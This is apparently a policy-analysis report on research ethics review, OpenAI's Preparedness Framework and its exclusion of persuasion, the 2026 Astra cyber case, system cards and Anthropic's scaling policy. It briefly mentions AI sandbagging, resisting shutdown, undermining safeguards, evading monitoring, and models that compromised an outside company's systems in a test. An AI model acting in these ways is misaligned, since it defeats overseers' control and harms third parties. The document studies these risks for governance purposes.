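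| Issue | Raised by researchers | Raised by panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who is represented in the data or among the users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent and data security | 14 | 6 |
| Involving affected people in design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use, meaning misuse by malicious people | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society, such as job loss from automation | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

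In 26 of the 35 proposals, the panel raised at least one risk that the researchers had missed. This is probably the best evidence that a second reader helps, because it comes from the documents rather than from opinions of the process. The second row is less encouraging. Many researchers wrote about harms to their participants, although the form was designed for harms to society, and one interviewee thought the exercise resembled an IRB review at a different stage.

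The evaluators surveyed the leaders of the seed projects and received answers from 23 of the 35. They also interviewed 16 people from 15 projects. Every respondent was willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), according to *Ethics and Society Review*, the journal version of the evaluation (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021).

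The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Four of the 16 could name a concrete change, and one had changed the project's main research question to focus on privacy. Six expected the review to shape their work later. Five saw no effect on their design, and the last had already collected the data that worried the panel. Some respondents counted as "willing" to take part again were also reluctant, since 37% of those whose projects had passed without a reply said they would do so only if required.

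These figures come from researchers' descriptions of their own behavior, although the interviewers came from outside the ESR and grant program faculty. The evaluators had no comparison group and no record of how participants thought about ethics beforehand, and some participants had applied to this program because of the ESR. The results also come from one wealthy university. Above all, the evaluation did not measure whether the ESR had prevented any harm, which would be very hard to do because many of the harms would occur years later and through other people's actions.

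In a later letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, worsening inequity in 60% and loss of privacy in 45%. These percentages show how often people discussed each risk and don't measure how often the harms happened. Job loss is not among the seven most common risks in the letter, even though it was the first thing the panel asked about the tutors.

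The letter describes one case in which the review had visible consequences. A team was developing an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and while writing its statement it realized that someone could use the tool to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the ESR, which began work on a framework for the misuse of AI in biomedicine. An IRB might never have seen the project, because it need not involve human subjects.

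Stanford HAI still asked applicants for an ESR statement in its *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*, so the process has at least continued beyond its pilot.

### Widen the IRB, add a board or rely on researchers?

An example from PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* illustrates the case for widening the IRB's mandate. In 2017 researchers claimed to have built an algorithm, trained on social media pictures, that could recognize sexual orientation from faces. Critics feared that repressive governments would use such software where homosexuality is illegal, but under the present rule an IRB could not count that danger.

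Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025), in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, propose extending research protections to cover harms to groups and telling participants about those harms when they consent. Their article drew 15 commentaries and an editorial. *Research and Reasons* (2025) defended the existing exclusion of group harms, while *Beyond Individual Responsibility* (2025) argued that these harms need structural remedies. Clear solutions remain hard to find, as the title of the reply to the commentaries, *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), suggests.

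The editorial came from people connected with the ESR. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, share the concern about groups but oppose making IRBs responsible for it. They describe the boards as overburdened and under-resourced, with members who lack adequate training and are poorly placed to predict downstream effects. They also argue that consent cannot deal with group harm, because someone who refuses to join a study is still harmed if other members of the group take part.

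That last point seems right about consent, but an IRB could still ask for changes to a study that threatened a group, whether or not a consent form would have helped. The objection about workload is also more about resources than principle, and it applies to the ESR too. Magnus has said that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is quite different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues think initial screening by staff or junior researchers could halve the number professors must read, which would still leave 2,000 of the 4,000.

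A wider mandate would also miss much privately funded work. *Broadening the Ethical Scope* (Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss, 2022) notes that only publicly funded research must undergo review, while private money pays for most machine learning applications in health care. Companies can choose to adopt a broader review without a change in the law. Microsoft's research division, for example, set up an ethics program in 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies.

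Political disagreement is a harder problem than workload. Somebody has to decide what counts as a harm to society, and one engineer told the interviewers they worried that grant decisions would turn into a score for scientific merit plus social good. Bernstein and colleagues reply that the panel should consist of respected professors from across the campus. This is not very reassuring, because professors at one university may share many views, and the founders admit that they have not yet included members of affected communities.

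A better reply is that the ESR mostly asks teams to reduce risks, not to show that their project is good for the world. People who disagree about whether schools should use AI tutors can still agree that the team should test them with poorer pupils. This reply fails when the disputed effect is the purpose of the research. If a team wants to find the most effective way to change voters' minds, there may be no safeguard that satisfies both a panelist who welcomes the result and one who fears it.

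The founders respond to concerns about academic freedom by saying that researchers can seek funding elsewhere. This answer works for one grant program but, as they acknowledge, much less well if every funder adopts the same review. Some engineers told the interviewers that a worrying subject may need more research. Even so, 11 of the 16 interviewees agreed to some degree that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of those stressed that researchers should first get the chance to revise. The founders also worry that the review could be so lenient that it only makes research look ethical. All 41 proposals passed, which is consistent with both good mitigation and lenient standards.

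The remaining option is to put the duty on researchers themselves. Waeiss and colleagues see the ESR as a way to do this, because researchers are the only people present at every stage of a project. They want universities to consider ethical conduct in promotions, and they want extra grant money to cover costly safeguards.

However, researchers who work alone do not seem to be very good at this. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which applicants for nanoscience grants had to list the possible environmental, health and societal effects of their work. Very few mentioned environmental effects, none mentioned future effects on society, and some said they felt "out of their depth". This experiment and the 26 proposals in which the ESR panel found something new suggest that researchers need an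 outsider to question them, whoever bears the final responsibility.

Funders could provide that outsider without creating another board. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) reports that the CHIPS and Science Act, a US law on technology and research funding, directs the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it reviews grant proposals. The NSF already asks applicants how their work might benefit society. Stanford HAI suggested that it also ask how the work might do harm, and that it add one or two suitable reviewers to its existing panels.

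### Is the United States alone?

Waeiss and colleagues state that only the United States prohibits research ethics committees from considering downstream consequences. The claim deserves some weight because it strengthens the case for giving IRBs a wider remit, which they oppose. But they offer no country-by-country comparison, which a claim about every other country would need.

European practice is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it. Under Horizon 2020, a former EU research program, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics review. Applicants completed a self-assessment, then outside experts screened many of the proposals and examined the most complex ones in more depth, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. At the European Research Council, safeguards that researchers promise for complex projects can become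 part of the grant contract, so they bind more strongly than a promise to the ESR. According to Stockholm University's *Ethics requirements from funding agencies*, many Swedish funders ask applicants how the expected benefits justify the research given its ethical problems. In Britain, ESRC's *Framework for research ethics* allows the funder to consider ending a grant if an ethics committee demands changes so large that the project no longer qualifies for support.

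None of this shows that the committees actually weigh harm to society. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that research ethics committees rely on principles from biomedicine, which concern the relationship between researcher and subject and are poorly suited to AI research. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, observes that ethics boards usually review machine learning projects when they involve human annotators or subjects, and rarely review wider effects on society. The United States may well be the only country with an explicit ban, but committees elsewhere that are free to consider these harms may still not do so.

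### The NeurIPS impact statements

AI researchers also tried to address societal harm at publication. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require a statement of each paper's broader impact, including possible harms. The rule covered even research with no human subjects, although researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns. Prunkl and colleagues report that 13 technically strong papers went to ethics advisers that year. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

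The organizers required the separate statement for one year, then replaced it in 2021 with a checklist covering ethics, societal impact and reproducibility. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these matters. The discussion of harms now had to fit within the page limit, so it competed for space with the technical work, although the organizers added a page.

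The arrangement is still roughly the same. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires the checklist and tells authors to consider negative effects on society, but does not require a section about them. The conference's code of ethics covers harms ranging from discrimination to environmental damage, and the conference refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers can comment on a paper but cannot reject it. The program chairs can reject a paper in extreme cases, which the NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes as rare.

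Review at this stage can change a project's description more easily than the project itself. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 papers submitted to ICLR, a similar conference that publishes rejected submissions along with their reviews. Reviewers had flagged each paper on ethical grounds, and after it was rejected or withdrawn, its authors resubmitted it elsewhere or posted it publicly. In 217 cases the authors changed nothing related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers (17%) showed changes to methods or procedures, such as removing identifying details or adding consent.

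The study leaves out projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, so it may underestimate the effect of ethics review. It also found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. Nishi and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing projects before researchers collect their data, as the ESR does. But the ESR also has less leverage once Stanford HAI has released the money. The founders planned to check on projects through annual grant reports. Comparing what the teams promised with what they later built would test the ESR much better than another survey.

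## How OpenAI's five criteria admit some dangers and leave out persuasion

Stanford's panel can withhold a grant, but a company that funds its own models doesn't need one, and its own policy determines much of what it examines before a release. OpenAI's policy is the Preparedness Framework, which it introduced as a "living document" about catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). Persuasion was one of the dangers the company tracked. In April 2025 OpenAI published a second version, which set five criteria for the dangers it watches most closely and dropped persuasion from the list.

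The 2025 conditions still seem to be in force, as OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework. In August 2026, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to update the framework. In November, it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* its safeguards for research, internal use and release.

### Five conditions, all of them required

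A Tracked Category is a capability that OpenAI measures at each covered deployment and prepares safeguards for in advance. The three categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on a similar framework from Meta.

The risk must be plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) leads to severe harm. This criterion sets no minimum probability, so a very unlikely chain of events passes if each step makes sense.

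The risk must also be measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". These tests measure what the model can do, so OpenAI can assess the risk of a biological attack, for example, without measuring the harm from one.

A risk counts as severe only if there is a plausible threat model, an account of who or what would cause the harm and how, in which the harm is large enough. The minimum is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. No other kind of harm counts, which matters a good deal when the criteria are applied to persuasion.

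"Net new" means new compared with what people could do with older tools, such as those of 2021. A well-funded state laboratory might have been able to make a certain pathogen in 2021, but the danger is still net new if a model lets someone with basic technical training make it.

Finally, the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. Either people feel it at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible measure would remedy it.

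A risk must meet every condition, so strength on one cannot make up for weakness on another. For example, a hypothetical risk with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 5,000 people has an expected toll of 50 deaths. It can meet the severity condition, while a second risk that is certain to kill 900 people cannot, although the second risk's expected toll is 18 times as high. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below the threshold. That is a fair answer if the other work has similar power over a release, but the framework doesn't give it that power.

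The 2021 baseline is one of the better features of the design, because a reckless rival can't take a capability off the list. But if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards for a listed capability. It must first confirm what happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, who warned of an accelerating "race to the bottom".

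### What tracking sets in motion

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A system reaches High if it makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it introduces a new way with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological one without human help |
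| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by sustaining progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

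Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group. The group can accept that the model is below the threshold, recommend safeguards or ask for a slower investigation by experts. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the biological agent. They include questions about laboratory troubleshooting and checks on whether the model can order materials online.

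Before releasing a model at the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and it has committed to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it had set automated monitors to watch all agentic uses of the model, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

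This was expensive. By August 18 OpenAI was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and it put the cost of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models used. (The company was also reacting to an earlier incident in which other models of its own had compromised an outside company's systems during a test, so the framework does not explain the whole slowdown.)

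On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient. It released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after the first warning.

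Tracking therefore had real effects on Astra, although OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued in 2025 that the sections on safeguards mostly specified no level of assurance and so committed OpenAI to little. Astra partly supports this criticism. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, it refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, a large improvement on the previous model's 59%. OpenAI has further layers of defense, but the framework gives no way to tell whether 91.5% is enough. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it seems not to have done so.

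### A waiting room without persuasion

Some capabilities fail the five conditions but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm". OpenAI puts these in Research Categories, where it promises to work out threat models, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test
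- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

A Research Category has no High or Critical threshold of its own, but it can still affect a release. For example, if a model is at High in cybersecurity and can also act alone for long periods, OpenAI may require a report on the safeguards against misaligned behavior. A Research Category can later become a Tracked Category.

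The requirements for this second list are looser, as the nuclear case shows. OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and anyone building a bomb would still need fissile material and specialized equipment. For these reasons, OpenAI left nuclear capabilities out of the Tracked Categories, but it kept them under study, which it did not do for persuasion.

### OpenAI's case for dropping persuasion

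The 2023 framework graded persuasion by level. Its Critical level, which thezvi quotes, described content able to "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" that went against their own interests. OpenAI's policy then was not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, so a finding about persuasion could in principle have stopped a launch.

In the 2025 change log, OpenAI said that other parts of the company would handle persuasion, through its Model Spec (the document that describes how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework gives two reasons for this, that many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) repeats the plan but adds no further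 reasons.

OpenAI cited, as evidence of its work on the societal side, its role in a group that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from and its support for state legislation on the same subject. Such records may help someone judge whether a video is real, but they do little for a person in a private conversation with Parley, the imaginary chatbot, because that person already knows they are talking to a machine.

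OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion fails. Difficulty of measurement alone can't be the reason, because the Research Categories are meant for severe risks that can't be measured. OpenAI must have thought either that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm as OpenAI defines it, or that its other policies dealt with the problem well enough.

Several critics told Goldman and Kahn that they disagreed with OpenAI's decision to leave out persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organization that fights AI-manipulated media, called it a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power" of language models. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said persuasion may be far more dangerous for children and people in authoritarian states than for the average adult. This is an objection to the severity threshold, since severe harm to one child will never meet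 it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might stop counting a risk just as their systems came close to posing it.

One AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the decision to leave out persuasion, anonymously because of his employer's rules. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, which is hard to evaluate before release and more "amorphous and ambivalent" than a weapons attack. His argument has some merit. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and propaganda presumably relies on much the same skill. But the knowledge needed to design a vaccine can also be dangerous, and OpenAI still tracks biology.

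The best objection to leaving out persuasion is thezvi's argument that society may be able to adapt to somewhat better propaganda but has no obvious response to a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. The point of a preparedness framework is to look for such a model before it exists. Readers can accept this argument without believing that such a model is close, so it is hard to rebut by citing the weakness of current systems.

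### What the 2026 experiments measured

Researchers can measure how persuasive a model is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with laypeople, elite competitive debaters and 19 professional canvassers from a British firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations. In text conversations, the canvassers shifted people's attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

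The AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to act. When the aim was a real donation to charity, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 points over a control group, and the AI raised it by between 16.6 and 26.0 points (95% interval). Participants rated the AI higher on all seven mechanisms the researchers had listed in advance, including stirring emotion and explaining what a donation would achieve.

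Tests of this sort can also show differences between models, which a developer would need to set a threshold. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from four companies. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

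OpenAI's condition is stricter than this, because a test must track the potential for *severe* harm, and a few points on an attitude scale are far from thousands of deaths. However, the tests for Tracked Categories also measure something far short of severe harm, such as how well a model answers laboratory questions. OpenAI even describes the danger from self-improvement as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with "hard-to-predict" consequences, but tracks it because it can test the underlying skill. Persuasion looks measurable by that standard too.

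Slow persuasion like Parley's is harder to test for. OpenAI wants tests that keep up with frequent releases, and testers can't spend several years tracking changes in people's opinions before each launch.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) identify another reason for caution in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. Most research on AI persuasion measures people under enforced exposure, where volunteers must have a conversation that a voter could leave.

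These are good reasons to doubt any single number, but they don't clearly justify leaving persuasion out. OpenAI seems to treat doubt in opposite ways depending on whether a capability is already on the list. If it is, doubt makes the company more careful, as when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not *rule out* the Critical level. But doubt about how to measure an unlisted capability counts against adding it. The second rule has a practical defense, since a company cannot make a release depend on a test it doesn't have. That explains only why persuasion is not a Tracked Category, and does not justify giving up the search for a test.

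### How severe, how new and how lasting?

Severe harm is harder to establish from these experiments. The AI that beat the canvassers shifted attitudes by nearly 13 percentage points in all, but a changed answer on an attitude scale harms nobody by itself. The result also doesn't show how Parley would affect its users' views over several years, when the effect might build up or fade.

Small effects can still matter across a large population. Suppose Parley talks to ten million voters and moves a net one in a hundred of them to the other side of a referendum question. Some referendums are decided by fewer than those 100,000 people, although the example probably overstates Parley's effect on the result, because not everyone who changes their opinion will vote accordingly. Under OpenAI's definition, the severity of this outcome could still be zero if it caused no deaths or economic harm, because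 the definition doesn't measure damage to a democracy.

Persuasion might also get people killed. Someone could use a chatbot to urge members of one group to attack another in thousands of private conversations, and propaganda has contributed to mass killing before. On a literal reading of the criteria, this scenario is a causal pathway and a threat model, so persuasion would be both plausible and severe. OpenAI evidently wants a more concrete scenario, perhaps because almost any capability could pass if a story like this were enough. That would be a sensible restriction, but the text doesn't include it.

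Propaganda is old, so whether AI persuasion is net new depends on scale, cost and who can do it. If each of Parley's ten million users has one persuasive conversation, that equals the career output of a thousand of the British canvassers. No small campaign could have bought that in 2021. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) suggest comparing what it costs to persuade a large number of voters by chatbot and by ordinary campaigning, rather than comparing persuasiveness alone. They count both whether people receive the message and whether they accept it. Getting people to receive it is much less of a problem for a chatbot they already use every day than for a campaign that must get voters to open a new app.

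The last condition, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. Opinions that drift over years do not change instantaneously, and people can change their minds again. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, with no sign of strengthening anyone's views. That effect is temporary, but it could last through the end of an election campaign, and voters cannot undo the result when their confidence returns. Whether the harm is remediable depends on whether OpenAI means the changed belief or what people did because of it.

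On this evidence, OpenAI can defend keeping persuasion out of the Tracked Categories. A gradual shift in opinion may well fail the last condition, and none of these experiments found a model close to the one described in 2023, which could convince almost anyone. Leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories is much harder to defend. A model that outperforms professional canvassers seems at least as worthy of study as a nuclear capability that OpenAI cannot fully test.

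### Manipulation returns in a legal document

Thirteen months after dropping persuasion, OpenAI listed "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The document defines manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. Its definition of systemic risk is also looser than the definition of severe harm in the older Preparedness Framework. It includes single incidents above a lower threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion but is not limited to them, so it leaves some room for other kinds of harm. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

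The list includes manipulation, cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For every risk except manipulation, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability, with examples. In the lowest tier for loss of control, a model shows deceptive behavior only in narrow scenarios that strongly prompt it. In the highest, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether the model is escaping human control. For manipulation, OpenAI gives a short paragraph instead of tiers and warns that the approach may change substantially. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks before deployment, but is still in the "early stages" of deciding how to assess manipulation.

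The missing tiers matter because OpenAI reviews the tiers when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Manipulation is within the scope of that review, but without tiers it has no clear way to affect the decision. OpenAI has not stated how manipulative a model would have to be before the company withheld it.

OpenAI's reason is that monitoring after release and other measures deal with many of these risks better than tests before release. This is at least partly right for influence operations. An operation consists of people, accounts and targets, which a company can't observe before the operation starts using its product. The same model can write an honest leaflet for a political party or a hundred fake letters from its supporters, and a test of writing skill won't distinguish between these uses.

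But monitoring works best when there is an operator to catch. When Parley itself slowly shifts opinion, no account has misbehaved, and each conversation may look innocent. To detect the shift, the company would have to compare changes in its users' opinions with changes among similar people who don't use the product, which is closer to an experiment than to what most companies mean by monitoring. Monitoring can also come too late, since banning a network of accounts a week after a vote doesn't change the result.

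The larger weakness in the argument is that a company can both test and monitor. OpenAI did both with Astra, testing its cyber skills before release and then monitoring its behavior in use. A persuasion test would not have to be the only safeguard. It could show that a new model was much more persuasive than the last one, and the monitoring team could use that result to decide how worried to be and where to look. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that such comparisons are feasible, and OpenAI could run them without promising to block a release over the result.

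### Which of Parley's harms get in

The five criteria clearly admit one of Parley's six harms, its help with a biological weapon. The description of this harm matches the High threshold for biology almost word for word, and meeting that threshold would require the developer to have safeguards in place before release.

The break-in would count less directly, as evidence about Parley's capabilities. The damage from one intrusion would probably be far below the severity threshold, but OpenAI tracks the ability that made the intrusion possible. At the High level, it requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use, and at the Critical level it requires them throughout development.

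OpenAI's criteria mostly leave out fraud. Cheap, fluent fraud in every language may well be net new, and total losses could in theory become enormous, but OpenAI has no category for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does report that the model handles requests to commit fraud more safely than its predecessor. It also covers self-harm and, for users under 18, emotional reliance, neither of which is a Tracked Category.

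Self-harm comes closer to meeting the criteria than it first appears. Each death is irreversible, and the Preparedness Framework, unlike the Frontier Governance Framework, does not require the deaths to come from a single incident. Across hundreds of millions of users, a small increase in risk could add up to thousands of deaths. For self-harm to qualify, someone would have to demonstrate that increase, show that it would not have happened with the tools of 2021, and find a test that predicts it.

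The criteria exclude the shift in opinion for the same reasons they exclude persuasion generally. Lost work like the tutors' could meet the severity threshold, because if AI displaced workers across a whole economy, their losses could easily exceed hundreds of billions of dollars. But the losses would build up over years, and governments could retrain or compensate the people affected. OpenAI could therefore regard the losses as neither instantaneous nor irremediable, even if no government actually helped.

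## What model and system cards report, and which findings can stop a release

Outsiders learn most of what a company found in its safety tests from the system card it publishes with a model. System cards grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted developers to publish a short card with every trained model. The card would show how well the model worked for different groups of people and list its main intended uses, its main intended users and the uses that were out of scope.

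"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The suggested uses include finding smiling photos and describing pictures to blind people. The card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use because the people who labeled the training images judged how faces looked, not how anyone felt. That warning could lead an employer to reconsider using the model to score job applicants' enthusiasm.

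But the label "out of scope" can also remove a harm from the assessment. A developer who declares a use out of scope has a reason not to test it, and the card then contains no bad results for it. Suppose the developer of Parley, the imaginary chatbot, writes that Parley is not a substitute for therapy. Distressed people will confide in it anyway, and the disclaimer will probably protect the developer better than it protects them. (Mitchell's team also asked for a discussion of risks and of especially fraught uses, so a conscientious developer would have raised the problem there.)

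The EU's AI Act addresses this with the concept of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behavior or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse along with those of the intended use. If that duty applied to Parley, the disclaimer about therapy would make no difference, because it is foreseeable that lonely people will use a sympathetic chatbot for therapy. However, the duty does not cover most general-purpose chatbots, and it would not protect the first people harmed by a truly new misuse.

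A general-purpose model hardly has an intended use, and its developer can add new uses after the card comes out. For example, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Developers of such models therefore tend to set the scope of their tests by listing dangers, including deliberate misuse, and a harm left off the list can go unassessed.

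### Anthropic's definition of catastrophe

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its list in a voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), or RSP, which took effect on July 8. The RSP covers "catastrophic risk", which generally means the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and sets no minimum for deaths or dollar losses.

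OpenAI's numerical minimum is easier to apply than Anthropic's definition, which leaves unclear whether an attack that killed 5,000 people would count. But Anthropic's definition can include the collapse of a political order, which OpenAI's figures cannot measure.

In practice, the policy's scope depends mostly on four thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
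- **Novel weapons:** a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new weapon, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- **Misaligned systems:** people rely heavily on an AI system with access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research:** AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated AI progress.

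For the last threshold, a dramatic acceleration means at least two years of normal progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold. Since July, Anthropic has made clear that it compares progress with the past trend, not with what would have happened without AI. If AI tools kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its usual rate, the threshold would not be crossed, even though the tools were responsible for half the progress. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives little cause to expect runaway progress.

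Cybersecurity is not on this list. Anthropic assesses it under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. For harms that are not catastrophic, Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. A usage policy restricts what customers may do with a model, but not when the company may release it.

### A release gate that depends on competitors

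Under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

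The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections.

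The argument about competitors is weakest when Anthropic is ahead, because its own decisions then set the pace. The first commitment reflects this, but the evidence it requires will be rare. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released their most capable public models two days apart.

The restriction to highly capable models also leaves a gap. A model that could help design a new pandemic weapon but could not automate AI research would trigger neither commitment to delay. Anthropic plans to protect such a model at least as strongly as its current ones and says it would "strongly consider" a pause if one would make its models safer. These measures may well be enough, but the company would decide at the time whether to pause.

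### Risk Reports and their outside readers

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on all its public models and some internal ones. The report must explain how the company chose which catastrophic threats to assess, what its tests found and how well its safeguards work. For each threat, it must estimate the remaining risk. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

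This last step resembles the imbalance in the US rule for review boards, which lets them count the good uses of knowledge but not the bad ones. The policy refers to benefits "to the world", which could include help with homework, medicine and much else, but the only risks it requires Anthropic to weigh against them are catastrophic ones. Anthropic could choose to count harm from fraud or emotional dependence as well.

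The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. If that decision rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is an example of such a case. Its chapter on misalignment builds an argument from eight numbered claims, including that the company's threat modeling is sufficient. The chapter also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Because the report assesses whether models like Claude are trustworthy, Claude's approval should count for much less than any mistakes it finds, which people can verify.

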